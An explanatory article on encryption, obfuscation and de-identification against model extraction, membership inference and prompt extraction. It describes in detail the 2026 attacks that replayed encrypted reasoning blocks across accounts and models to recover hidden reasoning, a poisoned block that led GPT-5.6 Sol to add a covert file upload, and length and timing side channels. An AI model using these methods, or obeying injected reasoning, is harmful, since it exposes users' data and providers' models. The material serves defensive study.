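# Encryption, obfuscation and de-identification as protections against reverse engineering of AI models

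## What a model's behaviour reveals, and three kinds of protection

Reverse engineering means examining a finished product to work out what is inside it or how its makers built it. With an AI model, it may aim to recover the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, the architecture, which is the plan for combining those numbers with an input, or the data on which the developer trained the model. A provider, the organisation that runs a model and offers access to it, can keep all of this on its own servers and still reveal some of it. The model computes every answer from its weights, so every answer carries some information about them. Security researchers call anyone who gathers such information to reconstruct something hidden an attacker, whether that person is a competitor, a criminal or an academic testing the defences.

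Three kinds of protection make the leaked information less useful. Encryption makes it unreadable without a key. Obfuscation makes it less exact, less complete or harder to use. De-identification removes its link to a particular person or source. A protection that defeats one attacker may not help against another, depending on how each attacker reaches the model and what they want from it.

### Routes to a model and what each exposes

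Most users reach a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, distinguishes this route from using a product that contains a model and from having full access to the model.

The output an API returns depends on the kind of model. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, returns a label and often a confidence score, the probability it assigns to that label. A language model returns text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs also return the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. An embedding model returns a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text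 or image. Models that reason before they answer also write a reasoning trace, which some providers replace with a shorter reasoning summary. An eavesdropper can also measure the length of a reply and the time it takes to arrive without reading the text. Such indirect traces are called side channels.

These outputs differ greatly in how much information they can reveal. A yes or no carries at most one bit. A probability printed to four decimal places can take 10,001 values, so it carries up to about 13 bits, and an embedding of a thousand such numbers carries up to a thousand times that. An attacker with a fixed number of queries would therefore much prefer numerical outputs.

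Products usually show less than an API, though MITRE warns that logs and metadata can reveal details of the model or its outputs. In a 2019 exercise in the catalogue, researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of the scoring model in an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. They studied the imitation and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably and let through.

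A model that runs on the user's phone, camera or computer arrives as a file. Anyone who can read that file has the exact weights and architecture, and can run the model as often as they like without being monitored. Even when attackers can't read the file, the hardware may leak information about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, cites researchers who recovered simple neural networks from a processor's electromagnetic emissions, and others who extracted parts of larger ones with Rowhammer, a technique that exploits electrical interference between neighbouring rows of a memory chip. MITRE accordingly advises providers to consider serving models from the cloud, which keeps the file out of users' hands but still leaves the API open to attack.

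### Four things to reconstruct, and how to measure success

An attacker may want a model's weights and architecture, its behaviour, its training data, or the hidden context of a conversation. Each needs its own measure of success, and a protection can do well on one measure but do nothing for another.

**Weights and architecture.** Vassilev and colleagues describe three ways to extract a model's weights and architecture, which they call model extraction: solving equations that relate the model's outputs to its weights, training a substitute on well-chosen queries, and reading side channels. The strictest measure of success compares each recovered weight with the true one. They report that queries cannot achieve an exact match for neural networks in general. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same, so an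 attacker cannot tell the two versions apart from their outputs. A weaker goal is functional equivalence, meaning agreement with the target on every possible input, but this is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases efficiently.

However, a result about only the hardest cases still leaves many easy ones. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, but consider partial recovery of key components a real risk.

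**Behaviour.** Most copying skips the weights. The attacker sends the target model M a set of inputs x₁, …, x_N, records the answers M(x₁), …, M(x_N), and trains a new model M′ to reproduce them. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker picks the M′ that minimises

Σᵢ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far the copy's answer lies from the target's. The size N of the collection depends on a query budget, which the attacker's money and the provider's limits set between them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers do it legitimately with their own models; rivals have also faced accusations of doing it to each other's.

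A copied model can be measured by its agreement, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the target, and by its accuracy, the share it answers correctly. If the target answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, a copy that reproduces every answer, including the mistakes, has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy. A copy that matches the 90 correct answers, corrects five of the mistakes and repeats the other five has 95% agreement and 95% accuracy. A competitor would prefer the second copy, but someone rehearsing an attack on the original would prefer the first because it shares the original's errors. In a 2020 exercise recorded by MITRE, researchers at Berkeley queried public machine-translation services, trained a replica of near-production quality, and found inputs that made it fail. The same inputs then made Google's and Systran's live services drop sentences and produce vulgar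 output.

An attacker may want to recover whole training records. Zhao and colleagues count a record d as extracted from a language model if some prompt p produces an output M(p) whose similarity to d exceeds a threshold τ. The share recovered is the number of extracted records divided by the total number of records. This share depends heavily on τ, because a lower threshold counts paraphrases as well as word-for-word copies. Zhao and colleagues also point out that average memorisation rates may look low even though models memorise rare or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, far more often than other text.

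Membership inference is the attempt to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, correctly identifying someone's record as part of it reveals their diagnosis. The attempt can work because training reduces the model's error on the training examples, so an unusually small error or unusually high confidence suggests that the record was among them. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. If an attack is tested on 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who were not, and it identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, it will be right about 50.25% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, yet ten people have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack finds while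 wrongly flagging almost no one else. Vassilev and colleagues compare attacks by a related figure, precision at low false-positive rates, which is the share of flagged records that were in the training data.

Other attacks on training data reveal less specific information. Model inversion searches for an input that the model recognises with high confidence, which produces a typical member of a category. For a face-recognition model, the result is a face that resembles the person's photographs but is not a copy of any one of them. Property inference estimates a fact about the whole dataset, such as the fraction of records with some sensitive attribute. MITRE grades membership inference and inversion "feasible", meaning shown in research, and model extraction "realized", meaning seen in actual incidents. On that evidence, extraction is the more pressing commercial problem. The grades are a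 weaker guide to privacy risk, because a successful membership test leaves no trace for anyone to report.

**Hidden context.** A language model computes its answer from all the text in its input, and the user has usually written only part of that text. An application's developer typically adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and may add retrieved documents. The model itself may add a reasoning trace. The answer can reveal any of this text. Zhao and colleagues treat prompts as commercial assets and say the attacker wants a reconstructed prompt that resembles the original and makes a model respond in the same way. The matching response matters more to a thief than the resemblance, because a paraphrase that produces the same product is as good as the original wording. A provider that checks only for verbatim leaks will therefore undercount its losses. Likewise, a reconstructed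 reasoning trace can train a student model as well as the original without matching it line by line.

An attack on one of the four targets can also help with an attack on another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they run from model to data or from model to model, and shows how attacks in the two groups can feed into each other. Stealing a model makes its training data easier to recover, because the thief can examine the model at leisure. Training-data extraction can reduce to membership inference, with the attacker generating many texts from the model and then testing which of them it has probably seen before. A provider that protects only its weights may therefore leave its users' records exposed, and vice versa.

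### Who can read it, how much it tells, and whom it concerns

Encryption controls who can read data. Wang and Luan write the protected form of data x as P(x; k), where k is a secret key. Cryptographers require that, for any two messages of equal length, nobody without k can feasibly tell which of them a given ciphertext contains. This requirement is strong, but it leaves length and timing visible, and anyone who holds the key can recover x in full.

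Obfuscation limits how much can be learned from what a provider releases. Every recipient gets the same reduced version, and no key restores the rest. Rounding a confidence score from 0.9241 to 0.9 and replacing a reasoning trace with a summary are both obfuscation, because they remove information. Scrambling a phone app's code so that it runs as before but a human can barely follow it is a weaker form, because the code still contains everything the app needs and the scrambling only makes it harder to find.

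De-identification makes information harder to link to a particular person. If a hospital deletes names from its records, the diagnoses stay readable and exact. The danger is re-identification, in which someone restores the names by matching the remaining birth dates and postcodes against another list.

| Protection | Question it settles | What a recipient gets | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
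| Encryption | Who can read it? | Everything with the key; length and timing without it | Possession of the key, stolen or lawful |
| Obfuscation | How much does it tell? | A coarser, shorter or more tangled version | More queries or more labour |
| De-identification | To whom can anyone tie it? | The content without the name or source | Other data about the same person |

Some techniques seem to fit two rows. If the hospital replaces each name with a random code and keeps the list of codes in a safe, it is de-identifying the records. The list works rather like a key, but anyone can still read the diagnoses, and only the link to the patient is gone. Adding random noise can serve either obfuscation or de-identification, depending on what the noise hides. A provider that adds noise to its confidence scores to hinder copying is obfuscating. Noise added during training so that no single person's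 record leaves a clear mark on the weights serves the purpose of de-identification. Differential privacy is the rigorous version, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result. Limits on the number of queries belong in none of the rows, since they leave each answer as informative as before.

### What the standard catalogues call these measures

The main reference works do not share this three-way division, and they use conflicting terms. Vassilev and colleagues arrange the NIST taxonomy by attack. Its categories include model extraction (NISTAML.031), data reconstruction (NISTAML.032), membership inference (NISTAML.033) and, for generative models, prompt extraction (NISTAML.035). They recommend differential privacy against data reconstruction and membership inference. They list query limits, detection of suspicious queries, and architectures that resist side-channel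 attacks as defences against model extraction, but warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round these defences.

MITRE comes closer to naming the three. Its entry "Encrypt Sensitive Information" (AML.M0012) covers models and other sensitive data. "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" (AML.M0002) means withholding the confidence scores, logits, class rankings, labels and embeddings that a model returns, or making them less precise. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, still uses an older name, "Passive AI Output Obfuscation". The new name limits the measure to models that classify or score things, which is reasonable because text can't be rounded as a score can. De-identification comes under "Generative AI Guardrails" (AML.M0020), a broad entry whose many parts include redacting personal information from prompts and responses.

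The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, a guide from a software-security community, calls the copying of a model's behaviour "model exfiltration", a phrase that elsewhere usually means stealing the weight file. Its counterpart to output obfuscation is "obscure confidence", and "sensitive output handling" covers detecting and masking names, phone numbers, passwords and similar details in a model's answers. The Exchange also uses "obfuscate" for data, in a control called "obfuscate training data". For the weight file itself, the *Critical AI Security Guidelines* recommend encrypting it in storage, obfuscating it while the model runs, and using trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator.

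According to PromptRiskDB, encrypting a model's outputs can keep adversaries from discovering sensitive information about the system. This works against an adversary who intercepts the outputs in transit, but not against one with an account, who receives them decrypted.

### Three queries and a complete model

Imagine a lender whose model takes two numbers about an applicant, x₁ for income and x₂ for debt, in some convenient units, and returns the probability that the loan is sound. The model is a logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest in statistics. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

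p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

The weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the bias is b = 0.5. An attacker knows the formula but none of these three values. The attacker can reverse the squeezing step by taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives back the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Three queries are then enough to find all three values.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equal to |
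|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.500 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.499 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.500 | w₂ + b |

The top row is the bias. Subtracting it from the other two rows gives w₁ = 1.999 and w₂ = −1.000, with the error coming only from printing four decimals. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries recover it in the same way. Swapping hidden units rules out exact recovery in neural networks, but a logistic regression has no hidden units, and any two different sets of weights and bias give different answers on some input.

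Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2016 against several online machine-learning services, on logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues credit them with the first model-stealing attacks.

Encrypting the connection would not protect the lender's model, because the attacker is the lawful recipient of the answer and the attacker's own computer decrypts it. Encrypting the weight file would not help either, because the attacker never accesses it. De-identifying the loan records used to train the model may protect past applicants, but the attacker wants the three parameters, which contain no names. Differential privacy would alter the parameters slightly during training, and the attacker would then recover the altered ones. Vassilev and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because its purpose is to protect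 the data. A query limit would have to allow no more than two queries, and MITRE concedes that such limits may fail against attacks that need few requests. Only obfuscation would reduce what each answer reveals, for example if the lender returned only a yes or no, or a rounder number.

Limiting what the output reveals to an attacker also limits what it tells the customer. A paying user must receive a useful, readable answer, and an attacker with a paid account receives the same one. The OWASP AI Exchange advises hiding the model's confidence, except in systems such as medical decision support, where doctors need to know how sure the model is. Providers of these systems can make the confidence figure less precise but cannot remove it, so it remains available to someone trying to copy the model.

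A provider can instead try to tell the two users apart by their conduct, but this has limits. Heavy use across an unusually wide range of inputs may point to an attempt at copying, but it may equally come from a researcher or a company testing the model thoroughly before relying on it. The OWASP AI Exchange concludes that exfiltration is typically hard to prevent wherever a provider allows intensive use, and that every alarm about such use needs further analysis before anyone can act on it.

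## Encrypted reasoning held by users

A provider can encrypt a model's reasoning trace before sending it to a customer, because the customer's software only has to store the trace and send it back. It cannot usefully encrypt the answer, which the customer needs to read. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all encrypt reasoning this way in their APIs. In 2026, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from all three companies' models without breaking the encryption, and the companies had to change their systems.

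### Why the trace leaves the provider's servers

Many API conversations are stateless, meaning the server keeps no record of earlier requests. The developer's software, called the client, resends the whole conversation each time, with the new message at the end. This design saves the provider storage and lets customers use the model even if their rules forbid the provider from keeping their data.

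A stateless design is awkward for a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose a travel company's assistant receives a request for a cheap flight to Lisbon. The model writes a page of reasoning, calls for a fare search, and stops until the results arrive. The company's software runs the search and sends the fares back in a second request. Without the earlier reasoning, the model has to work out again why the fares were needed and how to use them. Because the server keeps nothing between requests, the client, which here is the company's software, has to keep the reasoning.

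Sending a reasoning trace as ordinary text would expose it to competitors, who value full traces as training material for their own models. A trace can also contain things the model rightly left out of its answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft after reasoning in some detail about how thieves steal cars. The API therefore returns the trace as an encrypted block, often with a readable summary. When the user sends the block back with the next request, the provider decrypts it and adds the text to the model's input.

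### How authenticated encryption works

As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its encrypted reasoning blocks. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) concluded from the blocks' format and behaviour that they use authenticated encryption, a standard technique that hides a message and detects changes to it.

The provider holds a secret key K, a random string of bits. For each block it also picks a nonce N, a number that it must never use twice with the same key. In the two most common designs, which Green suspects Anthropic of using, the cipher turns K and N into a keystream S, a long string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. It then combines the keystream with the text P, bit by bit, to produce the ciphertext C:

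C = P ⊕ S.

The operation ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same keystream S a second time restores the text P, because P ⊕ S ⊕ S = P. The ciphertext is the same length as the text.

The nonce is meant to keep two texts from being encrypted with the same keystream. If they were, XORing their ciphertexts would cancel the keystream and leave the XOR of the two plaintexts (C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂), so anyone who could guess part of one text could read the corresponding part of the other.

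This much hides the text but does nothing to stop someone from changing it. Computers usually store the character "0" as 00110000 and "1" as 00110001. An attacker who flips the last bit of the right byte in the ciphertext turns a 0 into a 1 in the decrypted text, without ever learning the key or reading a word. Authenticated encryption therefore adds a tag:

T = MAC(K, N, A, C).

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that computes a short number, called a tag, from the key and everything else in the brackets. When a block comes back, the provider recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the new tag differs from the original. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of producing the right tag for an altered block.

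The remaining input, A, is the associated data. It is sent unencrypted, but the tag covers it, so any change to it will be detected. It might identify the model that produced the block or the account that requested it.

Encryption provides confidentiality, since only someone with K can read the trace. The tag provides integrity by letting the provider verify that it issued the block and that the block is unchanged. Neither by itself shows whether the block belongs to this customer and this point in the conversation. To check that, the provider must include the context in what the tag covers and verify it when the block returns. Otherwise, someone could reuse a valid block in a different context and the tag would still verify.

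### Blocks that worked in the wrong place

Green found the blocks through an error message while setting up an AI agent, and spent a weekend testing them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services rejected their own blocks when he had altered the protected parts. They accepted intact blocks sent back at the wrong point in a conversation, in other sessions, and even in sessions on other accounts.

Green inferred that each company probably used a single global key for all its customers, because a block from one account would fail the tag check on another if each account had its own key. The tests cannot rule out a system with several keys that picks the right one from a label in the block, but such a system would protect customers no better. A global key also concentrates risk, because even customers who ask a provider to retain none of their data depend on it, and every block in the world uses up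 nonces from the same supply. Green thought Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit too short. If the provider picks them at random, the chance of any repeat is about one in nine billion after four billion blocks, but nearly 40% after 280 trillion.

Green then checked whether the text in an accepted block reached the model. He had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then moved the block to a new session on a different account, where the number appeared in the answer. Extracting secrets reliably was harder, because a model he had told not to reveal something mostly complied, even after he moved the block. He reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI could not reproduce them, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers.

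By early July, Panfilov and colleagues had found a much more effective method. Providers train their leading models to refuse to disclose their reasoning and surround them with filters, but their smaller, cheaper models often lack these defences. If a small model accepts a block that a large one produced, an attacker can recover the large model's reasoning from the small model without defeating the large model's safeguards. The researchers tested which models accepted which blocks in July 2026.

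| Provider | Blocks that worked across models, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model tested accepted the others' blocks, except that only Claude Fable 5 accepted its own |
| Google | Every Gemini model tested accepted the others' blocks |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models accepted one another's blocks and those of older models; the older models accepted only their own |

The exception for Fable 5 is informative, because it means that Anthropic already had some way of restricting blocks to one model.

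Panfilov and colleagues could not compare the recovered reasoning with the original, which only the provider has, so they used the count of reasoning tokens that providers report for billing. They ran each model on 120 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, recovered the traces, and compared their token counts with the reported ones. The two counts were close for most problems, so the smaller model probably had not summarised the trace or stopped early, either of which would have made the recovered text too short. Some words could still be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token. A few wrong words would hardly matter to someone who wants training data, and neither would the price, which the researchers estimate at about $720 for 10,000 traces, or seven cents each.

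These attacks work without breaking the cipher, because the service must decrypt a model's earlier reasoning before the model can use it, and the model's output then goes to whoever sent the request. Cryptographers call a system that decrypts for people without the key a decryption oracle. An attacker with access to one doesn't need to steal the key. Binding can restrict which blocks the service decrypts and for whom, but some model must still receive the readable text. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless that model reliably refuses to repeat it.

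The missing context also let attackers use genuine blocks against other people. In one test, the researchers had a small model reason about an instruction to copy presentations to an outside server. They moved the block into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for help with a slide. The larger model treated the block as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the file. The tag was valid because OpenAI's service had issued the block. A user who continued a poisoned session would have seen nothing suspicious, because only the provider could decrypt the text containing the instruction.

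### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish logs of their AI agents so that others can study or repeat the work, and many of these logs still contain the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and the AI repository Hugging Face, decoded 315,320 blocks, and had a language model search them for private information. They report finding 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys for paid services.

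Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but a session has many blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one leak. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish a log. In the sessions of real users, the researchers found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Other sessions came from benchmarks in which a model books flights or fills in forms for an invented person, so some of the personal details are fictional. The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile, since it elsewhere reports 912 items across all sessions and 704 in real users' sessions.

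Some of the leaks came from attempts to prevent them. For example, a user asks an agent to remove all passwords before a project is made public. The agent rereads the conversation, lists the passwords in its hidden reasoning, and deletes them from the visible text. The user then publishes a log that looks clean but still contains the list. In real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

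Encryption hindered de-identification here because users could not remove names and passwords from text they could not read, while a stranger with an API account could recover that text. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone publishing a log to delete all the encrypted blocks if the agent has processed anything private.

### Tying a block to its conversation

The simplest fix is to put the customer's account identifier in the associated data. The provider already knows which account is making each request, so it can check that the identifier matches and reject blocks submitted from any other account, without storing anything. This would have protected the people who published logs, but it doesn't stop an attacker who generates blocks on their own account to copy the model.

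Stopping that attacker requires a tie to the conversation itself. Panfilov and colleagues propose using a hash function H, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character does. If rₙ is the reasoning in block n, the associated data of the next block would include

H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁),

where ‖ means joining pieces of text end to end, and s₁ and s₂ are salts, extra values that make the fingerprints harder to guess. Each block then carries a fingerprint of the block before it, along with the user and session it belongs to. An attacker who lifts block 7 out of a conversation and presents it alone fails the check, because block 6 is missing.

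Honest developers also fail this check when they edit a conversation for good reasons. A coding assistant that has exchanged 200 messages with a user may replace the first 150 with a summary, to save money and stay within the length the model can handle. The next block then refers to text that is no longer in the conversation. Developers also split a conversation to try two continuations, or switch to a cheaper model once the hard part is over. Tying a block to the complete earlier text, or to one model, would break these practices.

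To allow for conversations that are shortened or split, Panfilov and colleagues would accept a weaker guarantee in most cases, with the provider checking that the remaining blocks are in the right order but allowing gaps. The provider could do this with a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of individual blocks in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole session. If the provider keeps that fingerprint, or a few from lower in the tree, it can still check part of a conversation after the rest has been removed. When a conversation splits, each branch would keep the record up to that point.

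The researchers concede that an attacker could still replay an entire conversation in the right order, and they suggest that providers also refuse to accept any block twice. That rule would be hard to apply to a stateless API, because an ordinary client may resend its earlier blocks with every request, and the server would have to remember which blocks it had seen.

Providers can also forbid one model to read another's blocks. This stops attacks through the weaker model, but anyone who changes models loses the reasoning so far. A one-way rule reduces this loss by letting a well-protected new model read an old model's blocks, but not the reverse.

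New rules cannot protect blocks that are already public, because those blocks carry no context to check. To protect them, the provider has to retire the old key and refuse everything encrypted under it, which also stops customers from resuming any paused session. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and have its blocks reissued.

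A provider could avoid the problem by storing the reasoning traces itself and giving the client only a random reference number. This would require more storage and a more complicated API, and it would not suit customers who want the provider to keep nothing. Alternatively, the provider could delete the reasoning after each turn, as some already allow, and let the model start afresh.

### What the providers changed and measured

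By August 2026 the attacks in the paper had stopped working. But OpenAI's August fix missed a second kind of encrypted block, which the API uses for compressed conversations, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026). The security firm Xint found the gap, and OpenAI closed it on 23 October.

By then others had exploited the weakness on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an organised effort to extract reasoning from the company's models that began in the first week of July. It says the operators "did not break our encryption" but moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and had a model write it out. On 24 and 25 July alone, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*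 (2026). OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. It attributes the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

The campaign started about five weeks after Green published his tests. He had urged the providers to prevent blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he could not say what harm this would cause. The July requests suggest that he was right and that waiting for a demonstrated attack was a mistake.

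On 20 November, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI described its new defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The API now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning after it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning. Added classifiers check incoming requests, outgoing text, and the values that the model passes to outside tools, where reasoning might leak unnoticed.

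The company tested these defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The models adapted their tactics to the responses they got and knew only what an outside user could know. 日本時事新聞 reports that, on average, attacks on the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the defences it had at its September release, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current request, the average rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the rates for earlier requests applied to 16,000 attempts like those of July, the attackers would have obtained about 8,600 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

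The separate figure for current requests is useful because binding cannot help there. The model has only just written the reasoning, so the attacker has no old block to replay, and any protection must come from training and classifiers. For earlier requests, binding may have provided much of the protection, but the test cannot show how much because OpenAI changed the model and all the defences together. OpenAI made all the measurements itself and did not report how often the new defences block legitimate requests.

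Binding also creates problems for honest developers. Shortening a tool's output, summarising old messages or changing a setting halfway through a conversation can now cause the API to drop reasoning. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to the end of a conversation without editing what came before, or using its own compression feature, which preserves the reasoning that follows. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the software developer O'Shei (2026) objects to the secrecy itself, arguing that users pay for the reasoning tokens and that a trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Users could not read the encrypted block before binding either, but stronger protection closes the unofficial ways of seeing the reasoning.

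Anthropic had announced similar changes a month earlier. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the amount of data harvested by people copying its models had fallen by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Anthropic estimated losses to real attackers on its own platform, whereas OpenAI measured success in a test it had designed. Anthropic's measure is closer to what matters commercially, but it leaves out any extraction the company fails to detect.

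*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese journalist 许, describes Anthropic's measures against distillation. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history. Older models cannot read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced in response. A two-stage classifier screens for extraction attempts. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

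Anthropic says that its classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A company that sends a million legitimate requests could still have up to 1,000 refused, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. The rate also excludes developers whose software stopped working because it edited the history. Some of them had to rewrite their software. Anthropic acknowledges both burdens and says that it has also given up meaningful revenue, because the people copying its models were paying customers who bought trillions of tokens.

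### What length and timing still reveal

Even a perfectly bound block reveals its length. Green tested whether this could leak a secret that a model had been told never to disclose. He put the secret in the model's instructions. Then, posing as a user, he asked the model to do a short calculation in its reasoning if a particular bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, with the same visible reply in either case. The model did so, and the text of its replies did not reveal the bit. But when the bit was 1, the encrypted block was much longer and the reply took longer to arrive.

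He ran ten trials for each of eight bits, 80 in all, and the short and long cases differed clearly enough to reveal the secret. At that rate, a 16-character password would take 1,280 requests, which is slow. Timing alone gives a similar signal, so the method should also work through an ordinary chat window, where the user never receives a block.

Green points out that better encryption would not fix this, because the leak comes from the amount of reasoning. Padding the blocks would limit what their size reveals, to at most two bits per reply if the provider rounded every block up to one of four lengths. Hiding the time is much less practical, because a reply that was ready in two seconds might have to wait as long as one that took a minute. A provider that charges for reasoning by the token also has to tell the customer how many tokens it used, which reveals the length even if the blocks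 are padded.

A person who can watch the network, but has no account and no influence over the conversation, can exploit the same kind of signal. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece, but the size of the piece still depends on the length of the text, and the gaps between pieces depend on the speed of the model. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers on these patterns to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 language models. In a simulation with one such conversation for every 10,000 others, the classifiers for many of the models could find between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An internet provider or a government could use this to pick out people to investigate, although it would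 miss most of those who discussed the topic and would not learn what they had said.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft judged that its change had weakened the attack enough that it no longer posed a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Every method they tested made the topics harder to recognise but increased bandwidth use or delay, and none removed the signal completely.

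## Computing on encrypted data and inside sealed hardware

Encrypted reasoning leaked because the provider had to decrypt it before a model could use it. Almost all uses of encryption have the same weakness. Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as a weight file on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, such as a prompt sent to an API. But a processor normally computes on unencrypted data, so the software decrypts the prompt and the weights before the model runs, and whoever controls the machine can copy them.

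Three techniques can protect data while it is being used. A server can calculate on numbers that stay encrypted, several computers can calculate together while each holds only a meaningless part of every number, or a chip can decrypt the data in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't inspect. The techniques differ in whom they protect and from whom, but none stops a user from copying a model through its answers.

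### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on ciphertexts. When the user decrypts the result, it matches what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers. In a toy version, the user chooses a secret key s = 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 1,062 becomes 62. To encrypt a digit m, the user picks a random number a and a small random error e, computes

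b = s·a + 100m + e,

and sends the server the pair (a, b).

| | m | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 123 | 1 | 62 |
| Second number | 3 | 456 | −2 | 490 |
| Sum, as the server computes it | unknown to the server | 579 | unknown to the server | 552 |

The server adds the two values of a and the two values of b, and returns (579, 552). The user subtracts s·a from b, which gives 552 − 4,053 = −3,501, then adds 4,000 to bring the result into the range 0 to 999 and gets 499. This rounds to 500, so the answer is 5. The server has added 2 and 3 without learning either number or their sum.

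The errors protect the key. Without them, an attacker who knew a few of the messages could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations. With them, the attacker faces a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers if the key contains enough secret numbers. (Anyone could guess the toy key in a thousand tries.)

The errors also limit how much the server can compute. To multiply the encrypted 2 by a weight of 3, the server triples both parts of the pair. The result decrypts to 603, which still rounds to 600 and gives 6. But the error has also tripled, and once it reaches 50 the user will round to the wrong answer.

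A linear layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, which homomorphic schemes can do directly. Language models also need non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials and a division, and GELU, a curve that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. Homomorphic schemes can't compute these directly, so engineers replace each one with a polynomial of similar shape. Evaluating a polynomial means multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, often several times in a row. Computing x⁸, for example, takes three successive multiplications, for x², x⁴ and x⁸.

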